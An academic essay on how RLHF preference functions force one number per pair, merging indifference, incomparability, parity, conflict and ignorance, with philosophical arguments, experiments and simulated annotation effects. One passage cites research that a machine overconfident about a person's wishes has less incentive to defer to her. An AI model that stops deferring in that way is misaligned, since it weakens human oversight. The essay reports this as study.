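# Why a preference probability of one half conflates indifference, incomparability and parity

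## Pairwise preference functions and the ways a person can lack a preference

A preference function takes two options and returns the probability that someone prefers the first to the second. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit such functions to large collections of human comparisons and then use them to train the models further. This is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces to work from 2011 on inferring an objective from pairwise preferences. A preference function has to return a number for every pair, even when the person has no preference. One half is the obvious choice for those pairs, but the reasons for having no preference can be quite different.

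Suppose someone has asked a chatbot for comments on a job application letter. Response A is a thorough, blunt, line-by-line critique that calls the second paragraph a waste of the employer's time. Response B is brief and kind, with one real suggestion and some encouragement in four sentences. A person reads both carefully and cannot say which is better. A third response, A+, is identical to A except that it corrects A's misspelling of the employer's name. She prefers A+ to A without hesitation, but she still cannot say whether A+ or B is better.

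### What the function is and how comparisons train it

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition. For a given prompt, P(A over B) is a number from 0 to 1, and P(A over B) + P(B over A) = 1, so if one is one half, the other is too. A function that gives every pair a number is complete. Economists and decision theorists call a preference relation complete if it ranks every pair as better, worse or equal. A function that is complete in the first sense can describe the choices of a person whose own ranking has gaps.

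Each training record contains a prompt, two responses, and which of them a person picked. Training penalises the function by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the picked response (the cross-entropy loss). Suppose n people compare the same two responses and k of them pick A. If p is the probability the function gives to A, the loss is lowest when k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p) is highest, which happens at p = k/n. If five out of ten people pick A, p is one half. Munos and colleagues state the general result that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough function, the trained value is the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers the first response. Real data are much more limited, so the value for any one pair depends heavily on what the function has learned from similar pairs.

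The most common preference function is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a single score r, and the probability depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Elo chess ratings work similarly. A general preference model takes both responses together and returns the probability directly, without scores, so it can represent patterns that no set of scores can produce.

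Cycles are the standard example, and Munos and colleagues build one from people who mostly have no preference. There are three responses and three equally large groups of people. Everyone in group 1 prefers response 2 to response 1, everyone in group 2 prefers response 1 to response 3, and everyone in group 3 prefers response 3 to response 2. Each group's preference probability is one half on the other two pairs. Response 2 therefore beats response 1 with probability 2/3, because a third of the people are certain and the rest split evenly. In the same way, response 1 beats response 3 and response 3 beats response 2, each with probability 2/3. A general preference model can represent all three probabilities, but a Bradley–Terry model cannot. When fitted to equally many comparisons of each pair, it gives all three responses the same score and so predicts one half for every pair, although no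 pair in the data splits evenly.

A Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single score, so if P(A over B) is one half, A and B must have equal scores, and A+ must lead both by the same amount. If people pick A+ over A nine times in ten, the model must predict that they will pick A+ over B nine times in ten as well. The person in the example picks A+ over B only half the time. A general preference model can assign 0.9 to A+ over A and one half to both comparisons with B, but it doesn't explain why those two values are one half.

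### What the number is a probability of

There are at least three things that "the probability that A is preferred" could mean.

A preference probability could describe one person's choices over time, such as how often she picks A when offered A and B on twenty occasions. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 observation that people faced with the same choice repeatedly often pick differently, even when nothing suggests that their tastes have changed.

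The probability could instead be the share of people in a population who would pick A, which is how Munos and colleagues describe their own function. On this reading, it can be one half even when everyone has a firm preference, as long as half favour A and half favour B.

The probability could also be a degree of belief, meaning how confident a model is that this person prefers A. A model that has no relevant information about her or about letters of application might reasonably assign one half, and it should move off that value as it learns more. But the sum-to-one rule requires belief in "she prefers A" and belief in "she prefers B" to add up to one, which leaves nothing for "she prefers neither". If she is stuck between A and B, both beliefs ought to be close to zero. One can keep this reading by taking the belief to be about which response she would pick if forced to choose, but then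 it concerns her behaviour under pressure rather than her preference.

One half can be right on one of these readings and badly wrong on another. If half of a population always picks A and the other half always picks B, the share who pick A is one half, but each person's own frequency of picking A is 0 or 1. A model with enough information about a person would assign a probability close to 0 or 1 to that person picking A.

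### Six ways to be without a clear preference

Indifference is the judgement that two options are equally good. If the person is indifferent between A and B, she thinks A's thoroughness is worth exactly as much as B's kindness. Any small improvement to one of them should then make her prefer it.

Two options are incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them: neither is better, they are not equal, and they are not related in some further way. In the example, there would be no fact about how A as a whole compares with B as a whole, though there would still be facts about parts of the comparison, for instance that A is more thorough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incomparable" for this case and "incommensurable" for the wider one in which neither option is better and they are not equal, but several of the main authors treat the two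 words as synonyms.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has proposed parity as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Two options on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang explains parity in terms of the difference in value between two options. If one option is better, the difference has a size and favours one side. If they are equal, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither side. If they are incomparable, there is no difference in value, not even a zero one. If A and B are on a par, they are both good comments on the letter and similar in quality, but good in ways too different for "equal" to be the right word.

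Conflict is a state of the person. She sees strong considerations for A (the applicant will learn more from it) and strong considerations for B (the applicant may read it and not give up), and she cannot settle between them. This is close to Chang's general description of a hard choice, in which one option is better in some relevant respects, the other is better in others, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. We cannot infer from her conflict how the options compare, since they could be on a par or incomparable, or one could in fact be better.

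Noise is variation in a person's answers around a preference that she does have. She may slightly prefer B but choose A because she is tired, misreads a line or clicks the wrong button. Cailloux and Destercke take seriously the proposal that people's preferences might be complete and that noise explains every inconsistent answer. They doubt it mainly because answers also shift in predictable directions when only the form of the question changes, and random errors would not produce such shifts. In a study that Tversky and colleagues published in 1988, people considered two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. When 104 people chose directly, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12% gave answers that favoured the full clean-up.

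Ignorance is a lack of data or knowledge about a preference, which more evidence could remove. The person may not know something that bears on her judgement, such as whether A's advice about the second paragraph is correct. Or she may know what she prefers, but the model lacks that information because the developer has never asked her. Cailloux and Destercke draw a related distinction between formal models in which a pair stays incomparable even when the preference is fully specified and those in which a pair is undecided only because the modeller has too little information so far.

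The six can overlap. For example, a person can be conflicted, short of information and careless at once about two options that are on a par.

### The small-improvement argument

The odd thing about the example is that fixing the error in A did not help. If A and B had been equally good, it should have. Philosophers have turned this thought into an argument, which runs as follows for the comments on the letter:

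1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. Then A+ would be better than B, which contradicts step 3. So A and B are not equally good.
5. So A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equal to it.

Chang stresses that all the steps must use the same standard of comparison, here quality as comments on this letter. Correcting a misspelt name keeps to that standard, but if the improvement were a ten-dollar note attached to A, somebody could object that the standard had changed halfway through. She also addresses the worry that the improvement might be too small to notice. In her example, someone compares lemon sorbet and apple pie purely by how they taste to that person, and the improvement is whipped cream on the pie. If one dollop falls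 within the eater's margin of error, more cream and some cinnamon can be added until the pie is definitely tastier than it was. It may still not be tastier than the sorbet.

The argument began as a point about preferences. Chang notes that Leonard Savage used its premises in 1954 as a behavioural test to distinguish preference from indifference, and that Ronald de Sousa gave what she takes to be the first full version in 1974. Joseph Raz made it a test of value in 1986. According to Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), his "mark of incommensurability" was that neither of two options is better than the other, while some third option is, or could be, better than one of them but not the other. In his best-known case, a person is choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and making the legal career slightly better does not settle the choice.

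The three-group example from Munos and colleagues has the same pattern, though they do not comment on it. People in group 1 always prefer response 2 to response 1, and have a preference probability of one half between each of these and response 3. If response 2 is A+, response 1 is A and response 3 is B, these are the preferences of the person with the letter. For a consistent person, the two probabilities of one half cannot both mean "equally good", because response 2 would then be only as good as response 1.

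### Four explanations of the pattern

When a person cannot say which response is better, she may be reporting only that she fails to find one better. The argument depends on the stronger claim that neither response is better. That claim is true under two of the explanations and false under the other two.

Raz accepted that better, worse and equal are the only positive relations, and concluded that A and B are incomparable because none of the three holds between them. On this view, careful reading will not reveal how the two responses compare overall, because there is no answer to find.

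Chang accepts the stronger claim too, but denies that the usual three relations are the only ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her main argument for comparability using Mozart and a series of ever less creative sculptors. If A is made worse in small steps until it is a page of wrong advice, that page is plainly worse than B, and so comparable with it. The damage can then be undone one small step at a time. Chang finds it implausible that a small change in a single respect could make two such different things incomparable, so A itself must be comparable with B. Since A is not better than B, worse than it or equal to it, the two must stand in a fourth relation. The argument depends mostly on the principle about small changes, and several philosophers have disputed the argument.

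Wlodek Rabinowicz offers another account of parity, based directly on preferences. A is better than B when preferring A is rationally required, and the two are on a par when preferring either one is rationally permissible. Two sensible people could then prefer different comments on the letter without either making a mistake.

John Broome rejects the stronger claim. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (online 2009), an essay he first published in the 1990s, he asks whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive, and thinks that the question has no determinate answer. "Better comment" may be vague in the same way as "bald" or "red", with several acceptable ways to make it precise. A and A+ are both better than B on those that give more weight to thoroughness, while B is better than both on those that give more weight to tact. A+ is better than A on all of them. So "A+ is better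 than A" is definitely true, while "A+ is better than B" is neither definitely true nor definitely false, and vagueness can produce the whole pattern without any new relation. Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) criticizes the argument itself for failing to distinguish incomparability from this sort of indeterminacy.

Broome once had a stronger argument, that vagueness leaves no room for cases in which definitely neither option is better and they are definitely not equal. It relied on what he called the collapsing principle. Applied to value, the principle is that if it is definitely false that X is better than Y, but not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. In his chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, he concedes that Luke Elson has found a sound, though contrived, counterexample, and he now puts more weight on gradation. As B improves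 step by step, it seems to compare more favourably with A at each step. Vagueness can explain this, because more and more of the acceptable ways of making "better" precise favour B, whereas a range of steps over which definitely neither is better would seem to interrupt this progression.

Chang answers, in the same volume, that we can settle a vague question by decree but not a hard choice. If we stipulate that a certain man counts as bald, there is nothing left to ask, but if we stipulate that A is the better comment, the question of how the two really compare is still open. Defenders of vagueness have replied that only unease remains, because the stakes are high or because other people might have stipulated differently. Chang thinks the question stays open even when nobody is uneasy, as when a teacher compares two children's finger paintings.

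The last explanation is that one response is better or the two are exactly equal, but the person cannot tell which. Suppose B is better than A by more than a corrected name is worth. Then B is also better than A+, and if she could not see the first difference, there is no reason to expect her to see the second. On this view, step 1 of the argument is false, even though it sounds natural. An advantage of the view is that it needs only the three ordinary relations. Chang objects that ignorance is a strange diagnosis when the person has authority over the answer, as with what tastes better to her right now. In other cases, Chang argues, a person can be practically certain that neither option is better without meeting the standard for knowledge, just as someone can be certain enough that they switched off the kitchen lights not to go back and check. The objection about authority is stronger if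 the question is which response the person likes better than if it is which will do more for the applicant, since the second question depends on facts about employers that the person may well not know.

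## Why one number per pair cannot keep the states apart

Suppose the person with the letter neither prefers one of the two responses nor thinks them equally good. A preference function still has to describe the pair with a single number, because P(B over A) is one minus P(A over B). Indifference and the lack of any ranking therefore both get a probability of one half. This follows from the sum-to-one rule, so more data or a larger model will not separate them.

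### Two questions and four states

Economists usually build preference out of a weaker notion, "at least as good as". For two options this gives two yes-or-no questions, and the answers can come out in four ways:

| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | State |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | A is better |
| no | yes | B is better |
| yes | yes | A and B are equal |
| no | no | neither is better, and they are not equal |

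In a complete relation, the "no, no" row never occurs. If the small-improvement argument is sound, the person with the letter is in that row. Two answers per pair distinguish indifference from incomparability and parity, but those two states both fall in the "no, no" row, so anyone who accepts parity, Chang's fourth relation, needs more than two answers to tell them apart.

Suppose a single number, P(A over B), replaces the two answers and depends only on the row. If A and B are equal, swapping their names leaves the row unchanged, so P(A over B) must equal P(B over A). The two must sum to one, so each is one half. Swapping the names also leaves the "no, no" row unchanged, so incomparable options must get one half too, even if nobody believes they are equal.

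The same thing can be put as a formula. Let W(A, B) be 1 if A is at least as good as B and 0 if it is not. Then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{W(A,B) - W(B,A)}{2}$$

gives 1, 0, one half and one half for the four rows. The formula keeps the difference between the two answers and throws away their sum, which is 2 for equal options and 0 for options with no ranking. The sum is 1 only when one option is strictly better.

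In this sense the sum-to-one rule is a form of completeness. Economists who assume completeness explicitly assume that the "no, no" row is empty. Developers who use the sum-to-one rule don't have to make that assumption, but the rule gives them no separate way to represent the row.

### Dropping transitivity does not help

General preference models are meant to be more flexible than the Bradley–Terry model, but this rule still holds in them. Munos and colleagues assume it when they first define a preference model, calling it "antisymmetry". They argue against a different assumption, that preferences come from scores.

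Later work has kept the rule. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) propose a faster training algorithm for non-transitive preferences. They write that a preference should "naturally" satisfy the rule, and they repeat the rule immediately after defining non-transitive preference. Their algorithm also depends on it, because training is a game between two policies and the rule makes that game symmetric, so a single policy can play both sides.

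Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, apply the approach to diffusion models that generate images from text. They do not write the rule out, but their method uses a preference oracle to pick the preferred image from each pair and labels the other "rejected", so every pair has a winner.

Hu and colleagues motivate their method with rock, paper, scissors, which shows that transitivity and completeness are separate assumptions. The preferences form a cycle, so they are not transitive, but they are complete because every pair has a clear winner. Transitivity constrains how three pairs fit together, whereas the sum-to-one rule relates the two orders of a single pair.

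With ten options, a Bradley–Terry model has nine free parameters, because only the differences between its ten scores matter. A general preference model drops the scores and has 45 free parameters, one for each pair. It still has only one parameter per pair, so it cannot record a second fact about any of them. Two independent parameters per pair would require 90.

### The three groups again

In their example with three groups of people, Munos and colleagues set the preference probability to one half by default wherever a group has no stated preference between two responses. They don't say whether the people in the group think the responses are equal, cannot compare them, or are evenly divided. Their calculations come out the same in all three cases.

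The missing distinction also affects the population totals, including those that are not one half. For responses 2 and 1, the population value is 2/3 in favour of response 2. If the halves stand for people who have no preference, then a third of the population prefers response 2, nobody prefers response 1, and two thirds prefer neither. In a second population, two thirds firmly prefer response 2 and one third firmly prefers response 1. The preference function gives 2/3 for both populations, because the share preferring response 2 exceeds the share preferring response 1 by a third in each. A developer who replaced response 1 with response 2 would go against nobody's preference in the first population, but against the preference of one person in three in the second.

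This also makes it hard to read P as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response. In the first population, that probability is 1/3 for response 2 over response 1 and zero for the reverse, so the two probabilities do not sum to one. That reading fits the rule only if everyone has a preference, or if a person without one counts as half a vote for each side.

### Evidence for each option, kept separate

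So far we have assumed that a person either has a preference or lacks one. Real considerations come in degrees, and a model that allows for this shows that the problem extends well beyond a probability of one half. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person who judges an automated decision rule by several priorities, with weights that sum to one. Each priority on its own ranks all the possible rules completely and transitively, so indecision arises only when the priorities are combined.

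For a given pair, each priority favours one option by some amount between 0 and 1, or favours neither. Multiply each amount by the priority's weight, then add up everything that favours A and, separately, everything that favours B. Call the two totals s(A) and s(B). The model uses two quantities computed from them:

- the valence, s(A) + s(B), which measures how much evidence there is in total;
- the decisiveness, s(A) − s(B), which measures how far the evidence leans towards A.

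Two thresholds turn the valence and the lead into states. If the valence is below the first threshold, the person is indifferent, because neither option has much in its favor. Flanigan and Si's example is a runaway trolley that will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If the valence is high enough but the lead, in either direction, is less than a certain fraction of it, the person is in conflict, as when the choice is between one's mother and a thousand strangers. Otherwise the person has a preference. Indifference here does not require exact equality, since a person can lean slightly toward one option when little is at stake. The model also has a single answer for "conflict or incomparability", so it does not separate a person's difficulty in choosing from the options being incomparable.

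Suppose the person with the letter weights thoroughness and kindness equally. If A leads by 0.8 on thoroughness and B leads by 0.8 on kindness, the evidence for each response is 0.40. If two drafts differ only in trivial ways, the evidence for each might be 0.02.

What happens when she must pick one? In the simplest version of the model, the probability depends only on the decisiveness:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10\,(s(A) - s(B))}}$$

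The slope of 10 comes from Flanigan and Si's simulations. In their simulation of forced answers, they set both thresholds to 0.25, so the stronger side needs at least five thirds of the weaker side's evidence to count as preferred. The table applies these settings to five pairs of invented scores. The results are calculated from the model, not measured in people.

| s(A) | s(B) | Valence | Decisiveness | State | Forced choice: P(A over B) |
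|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | indifference | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | conflict | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | indifference | 0.73 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.10 | conflict | 0.73 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | preference for A | 0.73 |

The two rows at 0.50 are the familiar case. The three rows at 0.73 are worse, because 0.73 looks like a moderate preference for A, but the person has no preference in two of them.

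With these settings, a person whose forced-choice probability is between about 0.35 and 0.65 is always either indifferent or in conflict, so even a value of 0.6 means that the person has no preference. From about 0.65 to 0.92, and from about 0.08 to 0.35, all three states are possible. Only values above or below these ranges guarantee a preference, and even they don't show how much evidence there was for the other option. Scores of (0.30, 0) and (0.65, 0.35) both give a preference for A and a probability of 0.95, although the person with the second pair is overriding serious considerations for B. Different thresholds or a different slope would move the cut-offs, but the valence would still be missing at practically every value. This is easiest to see at one half.

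Flanigan and Si prove that their model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model and its relatives exactly when both thresholds are zero and every priority is separable. Zero thresholds rule out indifference and conflict. A priority is separable if what it favours in one case does not depend on what the system does in other cases. If only separability is dropped, comparisons can form cycles, so in this model, too, preferences can be non-transitive while the probabilities of the two answers still sum to one.

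Keeping two scores also has limits when priorities are not separable. Suppose someone wants two people to receive one gift each, and she is asked only who should get the first gift. Her answer depends entirely on who gets the second. If she averages over who might get the second gift, the evidence cancels and both scores are zero, which counts as indifference. If she considers the best case for each recipient, both scores are high, which counts as conflict. Either way, a forced choice gives each recipient a probability of one half. Flanigan and Si show that no number of such single-case comparisons can reveal how much weight she puts on such a priority, even if she cares about little else.

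### What a second number does and does not add

Fuzzy preference relations offer another way to keep two numbers per pair. In a fuzzy relation a statement can hold to any degree from 0 to 1. Let R(A, B) be the degree to which A is at least as good as B, and let R(B, A) vary independently. A simple convention gives "this and that" the smaller of the two degrees. Then A and B are equal to the degree

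$$\min\big(R(A,B),\; R(B,A)\big)$$

and neither better nor equal to the degree

$$\min\big(1 - R(A,B),\; 1 - R(B,A)\big).$$

If both numbers are 0.9, the options are equal to degree 0.9 and unranked to degree 0.1. If both are 0.1, the options are equal to degree 0.1 and unranked to degree 0.9.

If the two numbers must sum to one, both expressions become the smaller of R(A, B) and 1 − R(A, B), so the degree of equality equals the degree of being unranked. When R(A, B) is 0.73, for instance, both are 0.27. R(A, B) therefore cannot distinguish the two states at any value, and this result requires no assumptions about thresholds or noise.

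But a relation called "fuzzy" does not always have a second free number for each pair. According to *A note on the proportionality between some consistency indices in the AHP* (2012), people sometimes use "fuzzy preference relations" for reciprocal relations, in which the two entries for a pair must sum to one. These are mathematically the same as preference functions. In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), where people rate how strongly they prefer one option to another on a scale that goes up to 9, the two entries must instead multiply to one, so if someone rates A over B at 3, then B over A must be 1/3.

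In *Social Choice Rules Driven by Propositional Logic*, Camps, Mora and Saumell (2011) study voting and treat the share of people who hold an opinion as the degree of collective belief in it. The degrees of belief in "x is preferable to y" and in its negation need not sum to one. They interpret a sum below one as a lack of information and a sum above one as contradiction.

An example from Camps and colleagues shows how support for two opposite claims can sum to more than one. Of 15 voters, ten rank a above b, eleven rank b above c, and nine rank c above a. If a is better than b and b is better than c, then a is better than c, so the conclusion should have at least as much support as the weaker premise. Support for a over c therefore rises from six voters to ten, while support for c over a stays at nine, and the two add up to 19/15. Camps and colleagues then decide by the difference between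 the two numbers, so the extra information from keeping both doesn't affect the outcome.

The meaning of two numbers stored for a pair also depends on what they measure. If they are degrees of "at least as good as", two low numbers mean that the options are unranked, and two high numbers mean that they are equal. If they are Flanigan and Si's evidence scores, two low numbers mean that little is at stake, and two high numbers mean that there is conflict. If they are degrees of belief, two low numbers mean that information is lacking, and two high numbers mean that there is a contradiction. Storing two numbers lets a developer distinguish the low case from the high one, but to interpret 0.1 and 0.1, the developer would still need to know which question the annotators had answered.

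### The objection that P only predicts choices

A developer might reply that P is meant to predict which response people will pick, not to describe their state of mind, and that it predicts this correctly. In the table, the three people at 0.73 will pick A equally often if they have to choose, so a function that returns 0.73 for all of them is correct.

This defence holds only for forced choices. Flanigan and Si's model also gives probabilities for each answer when the person may say "indifferent" or "conflicted". With the same thresholds and slope, the person with scores (0.10, 0) always says that she is indifferent. The person with (0.45, 0.35) reports conflict about 68% of the time and picks A about 27% of the time. The person with (0.20, 0.10) reports conflict about 29% of the time and picks A about 56% of the time. These figures are again calculated from the model, but they show that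 the forced-choice probability, which is the same for all three people, does not predict even how often they pick A when other answers are allowed.

The defence also depends on P being used only to forecast what people will click. Flanigan and Si object that forced comparisons misrepresent the authority of an answer, because they treat a choice made under conflict or indifference as the same endorsement as a decisive judgement. That objection has little force against a forecast, but Munos and colleagues use P as the payoff when they train a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This use turns a prediction about forced choices into a standard for which responses the system should produce.

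## How a missing preference becomes a training label

Suppose the person with the letter works as an annotator. She sees A and B side by side with a button under each, and the next pair won't load until she presses one. She has no preference between A and B. What goes into the dataset depends on how she chooses a button, and then on what the developer does with her answer.

Flanigan and Si offer some evidence that people are often in this position. They re-examined 20 interviews in which Keswani and colleagues had given each person three choices between two patients who needed a kidney. Eighteen of the 20 people showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or remarking on how hard the choice was, and eight showed signs on at least two choices. One person, choosing between a patient with a dependent and ten more years to live and a patient with no dependents and twenty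 more years to live, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The count may overstate the problem, because people who think aloud also hedge about choices they would make the same way every time.

### Getting past the screen

The annotator could choose at random, with or without a coin. If she saw the pair twenty times, she would pick A about ten times, so the frequency would be near one half.

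She could also decide by whichever single consideration matters most to her. If she cares slightly more about thoroughness than about kindness, she picks A all twenty times. Her records then match those of someone who thinks A is far better.

Or she could fall back on a habit. If her habit is to pick the longer response, she again picks A every time. If it is to pick whatever is on the left, she picks A about half the time when the developer shuffles the sides, and every time when the developer always puts A on the left. Flanigan and Si consider a more personal habit, in which someone deciding which of several candidates receives something favours the one most like herself when she is undecided.

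So a missing preference produces a probability of one half only under some of these behaviours. Under the others it produces 0 or 1, and a developer who looked for missing preferences only among the pairs near one half would miss these cases. The answers would also look more consistent than most, because a fixed rule gives the same answer each time.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a related result about the person who does contradict herself. If she has to choose between incomparable options, she may pick A today and B next week, and she will look irrational to a system that learns from her choices. This can affect more than that one pair of options. In earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which the paper builds on, a machine has less incentive to defer to a person when it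 is too certain about what she wants and treats her as irrational. The proof concerns a person who randomises. If she always picked the more thorough option, the system would make the opposite mistake and learn a firm preference that she doesn't have.

### Randomising on purpose

The usual explanation for changing answers is noise. Economists have tested this explanation by repeating questions and telling people about the repetition.

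In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people to choose between lotteries with known odds and paid them for one randomly drawn round. In one part of the experiment, each question came up several times without warning, with other questions in between. In a later part, people answered the same question three times in a row, after being told they would. A person who has a preference and has just acted on it should give the same answer a few seconds later.

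When the same question was repeated far apart, 90% of people changed their answer at least once. When the repetitions came in a row and were announced, 71% did. For some questions, people could also pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% paid it at least once. In a questionnaire at the end, 79% of those who had changed their answers to questions repeated in a row said they had done so deliberately, mostly to hedge or diversify.

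Nearly all of this switching happened on what Agranov and Ortoleva call hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. These were not always the questions with the closest expected values or utilities, and the gap in expected utility poorly predicted who would switch. This is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model, in which answers vary most when two scores are close and only the gap between the scores matters.

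The result also doesn't depend entirely on small stakes or lotteries. In a follow-up with a single question and stakes ten times higher, half of the participants varied their answers across three announced repetitions. In two other follow-ups, 34% varied their answers when choosing between payments at different times, and 42% when dividing money among participants. None of these tasks is much like judging two comments on a letter, but dividing money at least involves a conflict between values.

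A person who randomises on purpose may still have a preference. Agranov and Ortoleva favour models in which her preference is complete, meaning that she can rank all her options, and in which she likes mixtures. In one such model, she is unsure how cautious to be, so she has several utility functions and judges each gamble by the least favourable of them. If one gamble does badly by one function and the other does badly by another, a mixture of the two can beat both. An annotator could do something similar by voting for thoroughness on one pair and kindness on the next, so that the chatbot learns some of each. The best mixture in the model need not be even, so deliberate randomisation can produce a frequency of 0.3 or 0.7 as easily as one half.

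Agranov and Ortoleva also point out that random tastes could still explain their data if a person's tastes can shift between two consecutive questions that she knows to be identical. They think this is an unusual way to understand random-taste models, but their experiment doesn't exclude it.

Other experiments have tried to separate a taste for mixtures from a real gap in the ranking. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) found that about half of their participants made choices that complete preferences could not explain, assuming certainty independence (roughly, that mixing two options with the same sure payment never changes which one a person prefers). Since either completeness or certainty independence could be the assumption that failed, they designed a second task to tell the two apart. They report that about half of the participants behaved as a model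 of incomplete preferences predicts, and that choice mistakes and distorted probabilities could not account for the pattern. In such models, which go back to the economist Truman Bewley, a person considers several probabilities at once and prefers one option only if it does better on all of them.

More recent studies explain randomised choice differently. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) built a mechanism that identifies the choices consistent with broad classes of complete preferences, so any other choice reveals an inability to rank. They attribute deliberate randomisation to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures*, an experiment preregistered in June 2025, gives less support to deliberate mixing. Under 15% of the observations fit a taste for mixtures, and about 75% fit choice that simply varies at random.

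It seems safe to conclude that noise around a settled preference does not explain all changes of mind, and that people often know they are switching. How much of the switching comes from incomplete preferences is still disputed. The dispute is hard to settle from a preference dataset, even in principle, because the dataset records which button a person pressed but not her reasons, and it usually has no second answer to the same question.

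### What forced answers do to the learned weights

These experiments measure what people do, but not what a learning algorithm infers from it. Flanigan and Si simulate that step, using the model of competing priorities from the previous section. Each decision has five candidates with five features each, and the simulated person gives each feature a weight. The algorithm has to recover the weights from forced comparisons between two candidates. It assumes the person always answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and it picks the questions that should be most informative.

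Flanigan and Si ran this for 40 sets of true weights and four ways of answering when undecided. In the first, the person answers as the algorithm assumes. In the other three, she flips a coin, goes by her most important priority that favours one candidate, or picks the candidate most like herself. In all four, she answers as the algorithm assumes whenever she has a preference.

The error was the sum of the absolute differences between the learned and the true weights, which can be at most 2. When the person answered as assumed, the error was negligible. For the other three behaviours, it was between 14% and 24% of the maximum. When people followed their weightiest priority, the learned weight on it was too high in 38 of the 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. When people favoured candidates like themselves, the learned weights shifted towards their own features in 35 of the 40 runs.

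The coin flip pushed the weights in neither of these directions, but it still caused errors, even though it seems like the honest way to report no preference. In the previous section, a person with evidence scores of 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B was in conflict, and the Bradley–Terry model predicted that she would pick A 73% of the time. If she flips a coin instead, she picks A 50% of the time, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to explain the drop from 73%, even though the coin caused it.

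Wrong weights don't always lead to wrong decisions. Flanigan and Si also measured how much value the learned rule loses when it picks a candidate, as a share of the gap between the best and the worst available choice:

| When undecided, the person | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| follows her weightiest priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| favours the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

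The first column supports forced choice, since even the worst of the three behaviours loses very little on average. If a developer wants a system that makes many small choices tolerably well, a two-button interface may be enough, and this simulation gives little reason to build a more complicated one.

But the loss is calculated from the weighted sum of all the priorities. When two options conflict and their sums are close, picking either one counts as almost no loss, however much the person would object to deciding by adding up priorities. Flanigan and Si say they do not claim that the rule with the highest sum is the one the person prefers most. So the low average losses show that forced answers recover the sum fairly well, but not whether the sum is the right target. The worst-case losses are a problem even for someone who accepts that target, because the developer doesn't know which decisions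 will produce them.

All of this comes from simulated people with five known features. Most of the true weight was also usually on one or two features, and people who weigh their priorities more evenly would probably be in conflict more often.

### What developers have done with the answers

A developer can let people answer without choosing either option, but then has to decide how to store those answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. If they chose a clip, the researchers recorded a label with all its weight on that clip. If they called the clips equally good, the researchers put half the weight on each. If they couldn't compare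 the clips, the researchers left the pair out of the database.

These rules distinguish indifference from the inability to compare, which an interface with only two buttons cannot do. But the database records the distinction only by omitting the pairs people could not compare, and the trained reward function still implies a preference probability for those pairs. Christiano and colleagues dealt with careless answers separately, by assuming a 10% chance that a person responds at random. If the scores alone imply a probability P, the model predicts 0.05 + 0.9P, which leaves a prediction of one half unchanged and keeps every prediction at or below 0.95.

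Leaving out the undecided answers also changes the ones that remain. Take the three people from the previous section who all pick A 73% of the time in a forced choice as the model describes it. The table shows the average label their answers would produce under two other arrangements, again calculated from Flanigan and Si's model with the same settings:

| s(A) | s(B) | State | Forced, as the model assumes | Forced, coin flip when undecided | Christiano and colleagues' rules |
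|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | indifference | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | conflict | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | preference for A | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The person in conflict says she cannot compare the options about 68% of the time. Once the developer discards those answers, A has won 85% of the rest. Her recorded preference for A is then stronger than that of the person who actually prefers A.

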